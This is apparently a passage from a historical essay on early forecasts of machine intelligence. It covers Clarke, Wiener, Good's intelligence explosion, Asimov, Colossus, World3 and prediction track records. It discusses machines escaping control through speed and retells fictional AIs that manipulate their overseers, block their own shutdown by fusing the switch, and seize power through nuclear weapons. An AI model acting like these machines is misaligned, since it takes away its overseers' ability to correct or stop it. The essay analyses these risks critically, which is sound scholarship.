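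This is the wording of the 1999 edition. In 1962 the figure for the 1970s can only have been a forecast, if Clarke gave it at all. The notes on the different editions in *Quotes* don't cover the densities, but they show that Clarke changed the size of a computer as complex as the brain. The 1962 text put it on a single floor of the Empire State Building, and the 1999 text said it would fit, in theory, inside a human skull. At 100,000 components per cubic foot, ten billion components take up 100,000 cubic feet, or a room 100 feet square and 10 feet high. That is about right for one floor of a skyscraper, whereas at a million per cubic foot they would need only a tenth of the space. So Clarke was probably already using the 1950s figure in the first edition.

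Between the 1950s and the 1960s, the density rose tenfold. At that rate, engineers starting in 1965 would need five decades, until 2015, to close the remaining 100,000-fold gap with the brain. At the hundredfold rate seen from the 1960s to the 1970s, they would have matched the brain in about 1990.

Clarke used the usual estimate at the time for the number of neurons in the whole brain, which Good's 1959 lecture also gives. Modern counts are higher, at about 86 billion, and the brain takes up only about a twentieth of a cubic foot. This gives a density of 1.7 trillion neurons per cubic foot, 17 times Clarke's figure. The correction delays the projected date by about 12 years on the slower trend and six on the faster one.

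It matters much more whether a neuron is only a switch. In the simplest model, a neuron fires when the signals that stimulate it outnumber those that inhibit it by more than some threshold. Good called this a slight oversimplification. But a neuron receives its signals through synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and these can change as the brain learns. Time's *The Cybernated Generation* gives each neuron several hundred routes to others, and quotes a Honeywell engineer who put the computer at about the level of an amoeba. In 1965 Good wrote of thousands of synapses for each neuron, and reported that a speaker at a recent meeting had suggested 300,000. If a machine needs one component for every synapse, the dates change like this:

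| What the machine has to match | Components needed per cubic foot | Tenfold growth a decade from 1965 | Hundredfold growth a decade from 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's brain, one component per neuron | 100 billion | 2015 | 1990 |
| Modern count, one component per neuron | 1.7 trillion | 2027 | 1996 |
| Modern count, 1,000 components per neuron | 1,700 trillion | 2057 | 2011 |
| Modern count, 300,000 components per neuron | 500,000 trillion | 2082 | 2024 |

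The calculation gives dates from 1990 to 2082. The latest is within two years of the date on Clarke's chart for machines more intelligent than people, but this is surely a coincidence. The calculation supports Clarke's view that engineers would eventually build such machines, but its range is so wide that it gives very little indication of when.

Clarke also noted that electronic parts were already a million times faster than neurons, and that designers can often trade speed for size. Taken literally, this trade would have closed the gap before he wrote the chapter. If one component does the work of a million neurons in turn, ten billion neurons need only 10,000 components, which engineers of the 1950s could fit into a tenth of a cubic foot. They still had no electronic brain, which would also need memory for the strength of every connection. With 1,000 connections per neuron, that is ten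 trillion numbers, enough to fill the main memories of about 300 million IBM 7090 computers at one number per word.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the work it does rather than the number of its parts. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with robot vision programs that do the same job, and concluded that matching the retina would take a billion computations a second. From this he extrapolated to ten trillion a second for the whole brain. His method doesn't depend on what a neuron is, but it assumes that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina. Even a correct estimate would give only the power a machine needs, and people would still have to find the program. A large processor in 2026 has more than 100 billion transistors, but it does nothing intelligent until somebody trains a model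 to run on it.

### Wiener on originality and speed

Clarke expected readers to object that a computer can do only what its makers programmed it to do. He replied by quoting Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The quotation matches *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article in which Wiener rejects the assumption that machines cannot be original.

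Wiener's best example was a program that played draughts. Its programmer gave it a list of things to consider, such as the pieces each side had lost and how freely the remaining pieces could move, and a weight for each. The program chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and went through the record of earlier games to find the weights that corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

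That disproves the claim that a machine can never do better than its designer. It is weaker evidence that a machine could do better at everything, because the programmer had chosen the game and decided which features of the board mattered.

Wiener's more original argument was about time. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but this could take years or generations, and their criticism of what the machine was doing "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". If a machine works a million times faster than a person, a person would need eleven and a half days to repeat one second of its reasoning step by step. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

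Clarke concluded that even machines less intelligent than people might escape from control "by sheer speed of operation". He seems to have written this well before 1999, because Scrapbox quotes the sentence with "men" where the last edition has "us". His argument is one of the strongest in the chapter because it doesn't depend on neurons or any theory of intelligence.

The owner of the bottle factory can remedy the problem by making the machine stop every Friday until somebody has checked the warehouse. The delay does little harm when the product is bottles, but in a war, a commander who waits for people to check each decision may lose to one who doesn't. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Their designers could not train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the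 game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning under those rules.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener worried about machines that worked too fast for people to supervise. I. J. Good thought that machines would also make themselves more intelligent. In his 1959 lecture, he wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

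*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes how machines might surpass people. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they can probably build one with the potential of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with the potential of a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine.

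The famous version of this argument dates from 1965. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at designing machines, among other activities, so it could design machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof", but it depends on several conditions.

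A machine able to design a better one must also be willing to do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself gradually with new equipment.

The argument also requires that machine intelligence can keep improving. Good considered the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would become unmanageable, like an oversized company or country. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such limit, but he offered no proof. The editor of the 1962 volume added that even an excellent machine might fail to solve some problems for a very long time, and gave psychical research as an example.

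Good said less about whether each improvement would be harder than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to design one that is twice as capable and works twice as fast. If the next doubling is no harder, the new machine finishes it in six months, its successor takes three, and so on, so any number of doublings fits into two years. If each doubling is twice as hard as the one before, every generation takes a year. If each is four times as hard, the generations take one, two, four, eight and sixteen years, so five doublings take 31 years.

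Good's premises don't determine which of these would happen. But he used "explosive" to mean only much faster than science had ever advanced, and a doubling every year would probably qualify. The slowest case would be much less dramatic, and people would have decades to respond.

Money was another condition. Good thought that a hundred billion dollars might pay for artificial copies of all the brain's neurons, at ten dollars each, but he doubted that anyone would provide it. To justify the expense, he took an estimate that the economist Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". On that valuation, £100 million would be well spent even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. If a disaster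 is as likely as a success and equally large, the calculation no longer justifies spending anything.

The explosion could happen without Good's last condition, but people might not benefit from it. The machine would be the last invention they needed to make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This safeguard is odd, because people could trust the machine's advice about controlling it only if it already aimed to help them. Good had put it better in 1959, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". People would have to do that before the explosion, while they were still designing the machines.

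Clarke adopted Good's argument in his 1968 essay. He called the process a chain reaction and thought each generation of computers might then last only a few months. He also repeated Good's belief that civilisation might need the machine to survive, since it could answer people's questions and solve their problems.

Clarke quoted Good's line about the last invention without the condition that the machine be docile. He may not have cut anything, because his wording is closer to a later sentence in Good's paper, which has no such condition and adds that the machine will probably arrive within the twentieth century. Even so, his readers learned of the intelligence explosion without learning what Good thought would make it safe. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes both of Good's sentences in *Technological Singularity*.

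Clarke did warn of the danger. Good had compared building the machine to playing with fire, which had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that people might now be the other animals. He also quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wondered whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called this phrase ominous and complained that hardly anyone studying the social effects of computers had faced the problem.

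### Would more intelligent machines be more cooperative?

In "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke dismissed the idea of hostile machines as too absurd to refute. He thought people who imagined them were projecting aggressive instincts that humans had inherited from the jungle. "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness," he wrote, and if people and machines ever went to war, he thought people would start it.

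He was right that engineers need not give a machine the temper of an ape. But a machine without malice may still do harm, as Wiener's bottle factory does, because it pursues the purpose people gave it, not the one they meant. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener warned that people who could not interrupt a machine had better be certain they had given it the purpose they wanted, and not "a colorful imitation of it". A more intelligent machine would be better at achieving its purpose, whether or not that purpose was good.

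The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of ending famine or of making as many bottles as possible. The Singularity Institute, an American organisation that studied the risks of AI, argued that the more likely danger was a machine indifferent to people, because it might put the scarce resources they need to survive to other uses.

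Clarke's own examples also count against him. In the same chapter, he pointed out that the more intelligent *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. He also thought intelligence develops through "struggle and conflict", and expected it to reach its full height in the harsh conditions of space. Machines that became intelligent that way might well have learned to compete. In the *Playboy* essay, he suggested that the machines might regard more than a million human beings as an epidemic and order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary. The remark was at least half a joke, but it doesn't suggest he was very confident that the machines would cooperate.

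Good was undecided about whether machines would cooperate. In his 1962 chapter he wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, because several might come into conflict. But in the next paragraph he supposed that the first American and Russian machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. The scenario resembles the story about the superpowers' war rooms that later readers associated with Clarke, and it appeared in the same year as Clarke's chart.

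Clarke's claim is easier to defend as a claim about the benefits of avoiding a fight. Suppose people and machines both want the same resources, worth 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 on average from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both, and intelligent negotiators ought to find one. Even if the machines had a 99% chance of winning, they could expect only 79.2 units from a war, so they would do better to let people keep any amount less than 20.8.

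But the people in this example can expect only 0.8 of a unit from fighting, so they would do better to accept one unit than to fight. Intelligence helps the two sides reach an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement fair. If the machines were so superior that a war would destroy only one unit, avoiding war would give them no reason to leave people more than about two units. The machines would also have to keep the agreement after people had lost any power to enforce it.

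Clarke could also say that he was predicting what people would build, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible. Engineers want useful machines and will try to give them helpful purposes. If they succeed, the most intelligent machines may also be the most cooperative. That seems to me the best case for Clarke's view, but it depends on the engineers succeeding, and Clarke wrote as though intelligence would bring cooperation by itself.

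### Partner or successor

Clarke thought that even a partnership with friendly machines would eventually end. He began the chapter with the ape-men who first used tools. The tools favoured those with better hands and brains, and so led to modern humans and the extinction of the ape-men. Clarke thought this was about to happen again, but this time the tool itself would be the successor. The novelist Samuel Butler had suggested much the same in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Clarke took the prospect calmly, arguing that nobody should expect the species to live for ever when no individual does.

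This is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the World Brain. A computer that works with humanity would have to go on serving people after surpassing them, and people would need to understand its advice well enough to accept or refuse it. Wiener doubted that intelligence and obedience could go together. He compared the problem to slavery, in which the owner wants a slave who is clever enough to help and completely subservient. He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman must often have ended up directing his master.

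The two ideas are consistent if the partnership comes first and the succession later. Clarke allowed for this when he wrote of a brief Golden Age, but he was vague about its length. In 1968 he thought people and machines could live side by side for at least many centuries, with few dealings and no conflicts. He compared the people of that time to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper as farmers while rejecting much of the technology around them.

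The Amish, however, live under laws that protect their farms and that their neighbours must also obey. Clarke's machines would be the neighbours and also the strongest power on the planet, and he didn't explain what would stop them from taking people's land if they had a use for it.

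## A machine consulted on world problems: reference service, adviser or ruler

It is easier to see how a machine could go from partner to successor, as Clarke expected, if one keeps its possible jobs apart.

Suppose a drought ruins a country's harvest and its government turns to a machine. A reference service returns documents, such as rainfall records and reports on earlier famines, and officials draw their own conclusions. An oracle works out an answer that is not in any document. It might calculate that the country will be 2 million tonnes of grain short by March, but it leaves any action to people. An adviser recommends buying 1.5 million tonnes at once and rationing the rest, and ministers normally follow its advice. A ruler orders the grain and issues the ration cards itself, and the ministers cannot stop it.

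An oracle has to reason, unlike a reference service. It differs from an adviser mostly in whether people habitually follow its answers. One government may usually ignore a machine's answers while the country next door uses the same machine to run its economy. An adviser becomes a ruler when refusing its advice no longer makes any difference. A machine that acts by itself, such as a thermostat, is not a ruler if its owner can turn it off.

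People who forecast a consulted machine often begin with one of these roles and finish with another, sometimes within a page.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) was a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed his review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published that October. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) points out that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France.

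Dubarle started with machines that engineers were already building or studying. One, a reference service, would compile a bibliography on any question from all the world's libraries. Another, already in use with anti-aircraft guns, predicted where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next. Dubarle then imagined a machine that would collect information about production and markets and work out how they would probably develop. He moved directly from this to an apparatus covering every political decision of a state, or of a single government for the planet.

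One phrase makes it unclear whether Dubarle's economic machine only forecasts or also advises. In the French text, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, the machine considers the *mesures* that it is possible to take, and *mesures* can mean either measurements or steps. The translation in Wiener's book has "quantities which it is possible to measure", so the machine only forecasts. If Dubarle meant steps that a government could take, which suits the context better, the machine also compares policies.

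Dubarle drew on game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against opponents who are trying to do the same, for the governing machine. The machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every field and the only one able to co-ordinate them all. The state could then, without violence, make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with its plan. Officials would still make the decisions, but other people could no longer refuse them.

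Dubarle thought this was some way off, because people change their behaviour when they hear a prediction. He mentioned the American election of the previous month, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted Harry Truman's defeat. Suppose a city has a million loaves for the week, and its households normally buy 900,000. If the machine forecasts enough bread, they buy as usual and the forecast comes true. If it forecasts a shortage, worried households try to buy 1.2 million loaves, and that forecast also comes true. Even a machine used only to answer questions could therefore determine whether the city runs out of bread.

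He saw only two ways to make such predictions stable. Either most people would understand too little to react, and better-informed players would exploit them, or people would willingly leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which the masses' "statistical happiness" depended on deliberate injustice. The bread example suggests he was too gloomy, since the forecast of plenty is stable even when everybody knows about it. But whoever chooses which forecast to publish has a good deal of power.

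In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener replied that Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He saw the danger as a person or group using it to control everybody else. Wiener thought something like it was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, as a mechanical technique for making policy rather than a single computer. He and Dubarle disagreed less than it first appears, because in Dubarle's article the state, not the machine, wins the game. Wiener added that people could not escape responsibility by handing a decision to a machine, or to an army or a corporation that worked like one.

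### How advisers become rulers in fiction

Novelists and short-story writers could show a machine moving from one role to another. Asimov (1950) ended *I, Robot* with "The Evitable Conflict", which is set in 2052 according to Deseret News (2026). Four Machines, one for each region of the world, calculate what to produce, where to build factories and how many workers each project needs. They have ended famine and unemployment. Executives supply the data and carry out the results, though nothing forces them to. "We do what it says," one regional official explains, before calling his Machine a mere convenience. No one can check the Machines' reasoning, because engineers reached the design in ten steps, using each brain to calculate a more complicated one.

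Then small things go wrong. A steel company overproduces, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule and the output of a mercury mine drops. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, discovers that several of the people responsible belong to a society opposed to the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' correct advice and wants to outlaw the society.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead thinks the Machines know who disobeys them and by how much, and adjust their advice accordingly. If a Machine wants 100,000 tonnes of steel from a director who always makes a tenth more than it recommends, it can recommend about 91,000. She believes the remaining errors are deliberate, and just large enough to make the Machines' opponents lose their jobs.

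If Calvin is right, the Machines already rule, and even people's refusals of their advice are part of their plan. But she admits she is guessing, and most of the facts fit Byerley's explanation equally well. When he asks a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation". People advised by a machine that can predict them this well would find it hard to tell whether they were still free to refuse. Asimov also gives his Machines a reason to stop people from rejecting good advice, because the First Law of Robotics, as Calvin extends it, forbids them to let humanity come to harm through inaction.

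Eight years later, Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* gave several of the roles to one computer, Multivac. Anybody can walk into a booth, type a question and get an answer within minutes. At eighteen, everyone has to tell Multivac their most secret thoughts, and an official thinks people need the answers as a personal benefit in return for their privacy. Multivac also directs the economy and gives the authorities a daily list of the crimes it predicts, so they can prevent them. An elected chairman is in charge, but the daily report is six inches thick, too long for any human to read. He is pleased with the results and plans to have Multivac predict diseases too.

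Multivac forecasts an attack on itself. Officials watch Joseph Manners, confine him to his house and then arrest him, while the probability of the attack rises from 12.3 to 22.4 per cent. His sixteen-year-old son goes to a booth and asks how to help him. Multivac sends the boy to a lever that would burn out so many of its circuits that repairs would take a month, and guards catch him just in time. Multivac had picked the family for this purpose and brought about the father's arrest. When an official asks what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

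Multivac has no hands, so it acts through a boy who trusts its answer without understanding it, although the answer is a good one in that the officials do release his father. Restricting a machine to answering questions is therefore a weak safeguard if people will do whatever it tells them.

The supercomputer in *Answer* (Brown, 1954) stops being an oracle even sooner. In Clarke's retelling, it secures its power supply before it answers the question about God. In Brown's own text, it has just been connected to the computers of 96 billion planets and answers at once. People could believe they had built a reference service until a man leaps for the switch, when a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

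The British writer D. F. Jones left out the advisory stage in his novel *Colossus* (1966). The American president puts a computer in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, and Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes his announcement that defence is now "the responsibility of a machine". Its builders have made it impossible to interfere with. The Soviet Union turns out to have a similar computer, Guardian, and the two link up. When the leaders cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore it. Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, explains that the combined machine then controls world policy because it controls the world's nuclear weapons.

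People let Colossus decide one subject without a veto, and it uses the weapons to take over the rest, although nobody asks it how to govern the world. In the film of the novel, as quoted in Strange Horizons, Colossus says that people built it to prevent war and that "This objective is now attained." The plan for the superpowers' war rooms that readers credit to Clarke has the same partners but a safer order of events, because the governments learn to co-operate before they install the computer.

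These plots are better evidence of what people feared than of what machines would do. Writers need something to go wrong, so they had little reason to write about a committee sensibly rejecting a computer's advice. But the stories do show three ways people could lack an effective veto over a machine. They may never have had one, they may stop using it, or the machine may anticipate their veto and compensate for it.

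### World3 and the Sussex critics

In the summer of 1970, researchers at MIT began a real consultation of this kind. The Club of Rome, a private international group concerned with long-term problems, had asked them to study what would happen if the world's population and economy kept growing. They built a computer model, World3, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to the general public. World3 was not intelligent and only worked out the consequences of equations the team had written.

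The model tracks population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. The Club of Rome's web page on *The Limits to Growth* describes these as the five factors that determine and ultimately limit growth. The computer works forward from 1900 to 2100 in short steps, calculating each quantity from the others. Industrial output includes new factories, so industry grows exponentially and uses resources faster and faster. As the best ores run out, mining takes a larger share of machinery, leaving less investment for everything else. Eventually factories wear out faster than companies replace them. Industrial output then falls, and farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they rely on.

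In the standard run, the team assumed no major change in the relationships that had governed the world up to 1970. Industrial output turns down early in the twenty-first century. Population keeps growing for some decades, then falls from around the middle of the century as shortages of food and medical care raise the death rate. The researchers deliberately kept the time scale on their charts vague because they trusted the general pattern more than the exact dates. In the text, they expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. On its page, the Club of Rome is less precise, doubting that growth can continue "much beyond the year 2100, if that long".

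The team then changed the assumptions and ran the model again.

| What the team assumed | What happened in the model |
|---|---|
| No major change (the standard run) | Industry declines as resources run out, and population falls later |
| Twice the resources | Industry grows for longer, until pollution cuts food production and raises the death rate |
| Constant population from 1975, but no other change | Output per person keeps growing, then industry suddenly collapses as resources run out |
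| Ample resources, pollution controls, higher farm yields and perfect birth control | Growth lasts longer but still ends before 2100 |
| Better technology, with limits on both population and industrial capital | A steady state that lasts until 2100 |

A constant population was not enough because industrial capital could still grow without restriction, as a caption in *The Limits to Growth* explains. The researchers concluded that people should limit both population and capital. World3 could only calculate what would follow from a given set of assumptions. The people who ran it gave the advice, and no major government took up their proposal to stop growth.

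In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex published a critique of the MIT model, *Thinking About the Future*, edited by H. S. D. Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They argued that the model's conclusions followed from its assumptions. The MIT team had few data on pollution or resources, averaged rich and poor countries together, and let technology improve once or twice instead of continuously. When the Sussex group made resource supplies and pollution control improve a little every year, they could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely. Freeman called his chapter "Malthus with a Computer", after the English economist who warned in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply.

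A calculation with resources alone shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In World3, the world of 1970 had enough resources for about 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, they last only about 60 years, and doubling the stock adds just 16 more, which supports the MIT team. But if people also learn each year to make the same goods with 5 per cent less material, use falls by about 1 per cent a year. Total future use then comes to no more than about 100 years' supply at the 1970 rate, so the resources never run out.

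In a reply printed with the criticism, the MIT team objected that new technology takes time, costs money and has side effects, so nobody should assume it will keep improving for ever. They also argued that the tendency to grow too far and then collapse came from exponential growth, finite limits and slow reactions, and did not depend on exact figures. This is true of the model, but the two sides disagreed about whether technology can keep moving the limits. The team attributed the dispute to different views of humanity's place in the world, and saw no objective way to choose between them.

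Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared observed data with four scenarios from an updated World3. The best matches were a scenario with more abundant resources, which ends in collapse, and one in which technology makes the decline much milder. The scenarios differ little before about 2020, so half a century of data could not show which was right.

### Facts, calculations and ends

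The argument about World3 was partly about missing information, such as how much ore was left and how pollution affected health. The two sides also disagreed about goals, including how much people should give up for the sake of those alive in 2100. Calculation played only a small part, because a computer of 1970 could handle the equations and a much faster one would have given the same results sooner.

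How much a cleverer machine could help with missing information depends on why it is missing. If somebody has published the fact, a good reference service is enough. If nobody knows it, the machine may suggest the best experiment, but someone must still carry it out and wait for the result. People also know things they cannot put into words. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines cannot replace expert cotton buyers, who judge a bale by feeling a tuft and cannot explain what they are testing. A machine might learn to do this without an explanation if it were trained on thousands of tufts the buyers had already graded. Deliberate deception would be harder to overcome, for example if a government lied about how many missiles it had.

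The machine has the clearest advantage when people have the facts and agree on the goal but cannot work out the best plan, as when a relief agency has to supply a hundred ports with too few ships. It still could not do some calculations. For example, if small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. Forecasts about people are harder still because, as Dubarle noticed, people may hear them and react.

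People can disagree about ends, however, without either side making a mistake that a machine could correct. Suppose that a policy of rapid growth gives people a living standard of 10 for fifty years and then 2 for the next fifty, while a policy of restraint gives them 6 throughout. The total over the century is the same. Someone who cares most about the worst-off will prefer restraint, and someone who puts the present generation first will prefer growth.

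Wiener called the ability to choose purposes "know-what", and thought his country had much less of it than know-how. He told of an American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, and after a week or two it was clear that he was interested in the mechanism, not the music. A machine could still narrow some disagreements about purposes. It might show two governments that they want the same thing and disagree only about a fact, or find a bargain that both prefer to war.

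At the end of Asimov's story, Calvin goes much further and supposes that only the Machines know what is ultimately good for humanity, which might be a return to farming or even a society divided into castes. She treats finding that good as a calculation with too many factors for people to handle. That makes sense only if there is a correct answer about how people should live, which philosophers dispute. Even if the Machines had found it, people in the lowest caste would surely want to know the reasons, and Calvin expects the Machines to keep them secret.

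Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, made a more practical point in *Le Monde* in 1980. He wrote that people always think up the questions, and that governing machines make their owners more effective but not wiser. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint his article beside Dubarle's. A government that asks a machine to choose between growth and restraint must first tell it how much the later fifty years matter compared with the earlier ones. If ministers leave that judgment to the machine too, the machine is making the decision, even if a minister signs the order.

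## The dates given for thinking machines, then and since

In the 1960s, nobody had built a machine that could answer such a question. The best-known researchers' guesses about how long building one would take ranged from ten years to more than a hundred.

### Ten years, fifty years, a hundred years

In his 1950 paper, Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough in typed conversation that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He thought such a program would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if none of their work had to be discarded. He then suggested that it would be quicker to build a simple machine and teach it like a child.

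By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about a billion binary digits of memory, but no program could converse as well as Turing had predicted. He was roughly 25 years too early. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The participants took the model for the person 73 per cent of the time.

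Turing also gave a much later date. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are compatible, because the other one was for a far easier test of five minutes with an average questioner.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were much bolder. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They expected computers to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired in the same period. They had some reason for confidence, because one of their programs had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. But this success was poor evidence of how long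 the other achievements would take. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the field, liked his brother's comparison of such reasoning to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), published by RAND, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer tried to improve on individual guesses by using the Delphi method. They sent questionnaires to panels of experts in four rounds. After each round they showed the experts how the group had answered, and asked those with unusual answers to explain or revise them. The median date was 1976 for automated libraries that could look up and copy documents, and 1990 for a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". Comprehending a test meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.

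These experts placed a clever machine only 14 years after the library, whereas Clarke's chart puts about 70 years between the library and machines that exceed human intelligence. The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who move their answers towards the group's median make the answers more alike without learning anything new about computers.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this.

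| Author and year | Event | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | An average questioner identifies the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Met about 25 years late |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Date not reached |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | World chess champion | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
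| Simon and Newell, 1958 | An important new theorem | 1968 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| Clarke's chart, 1962 | Artificial intelligence | About 2000 | Too vague to judge |
| Clarke's chart, 1962 | Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | Date not reached |
| Clarke's chart, 1962 | World Brain | 2100 | Date not reached |
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Automated libraries look up and copy documents | 1976 | Partly met: computers searched references, but readers usually got the papers by other means |
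| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Missed by decades |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Simon, 1965 | Any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence substantially solved | Within a generation, or by about 1997 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing capacity | About 2020 | Depends on the estimate for the brain |
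| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level intelligence | 2029 | Date not reached |

Less famous researchers made rather better forecasts. In 1972 Donald Michie, another of Turing's wartime colleagues, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them expected it to take 50 years or more, which meant 2022 at the earliest. The field had grown more pessimistic since Minsky's book, which may explain some of the difference. Michie also asked people who would probably never have published a date, while those who did publish one tended to be enthusiasts.

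### Why Clarke's date was so late

Clarke's 2080 and 2100 look surprisingly cautious for a man who complained that scientists lacked imagination. This is partly because they date later events than the arrival of artificial intelligence, which his chart puts at about 2000, much as Turing did. Clarke then allowed about eighty years for machines to surpass people. According to Good, machines would make that progress quickly by designing their successors, but Clarke drew up the chart before Good published the famous version of this argument.

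Clarke also had less reason to predict an early date. Simon and Newell were extrapolating from programs they had written, and researchers who want grants benefit from promising results soon. Clarke was not seeking funding, and his chart had room for dates as late as 2100.

Clarke's later forecasts gave much nearer dates. The chart's 2080 was 118 years ahead, but his 2001 for ultraintelligent machines was only about 31 years ahead, and his 2020 for human-level AI, from a chronology he wrote in 1999, was 21 years ahead. Human-level AI is a less demanding goal, which partly explains the nearer date. Even so, Clarke was more cautious in 1962, when computers could do very little, than he was after AI researchers had faced three decades of disappointment.

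### Always about twenty years away

Clarke's last date was typical. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, and found that more than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts were alike in this. Predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come, which is a reason to distrust the later ones.

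A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest readers and far enough off that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. But the cluster of predictions around that distance doesn't prove that forecasters choose it for these reasons. Someone who expects thinking machines in 300 years has little reason to write about them, so published predictions are bound to favour nearer dates.

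*Scoring the Big Three's Predictive Performance* (2022), by the consultancy Arb Research, covers predictions on all subjects by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned it to find out whether long-range forecasts were useful. The researchers searched the three writers' non-fiction for predictions definite enough to check, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and estimated how hard it had been to make at the time.

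| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
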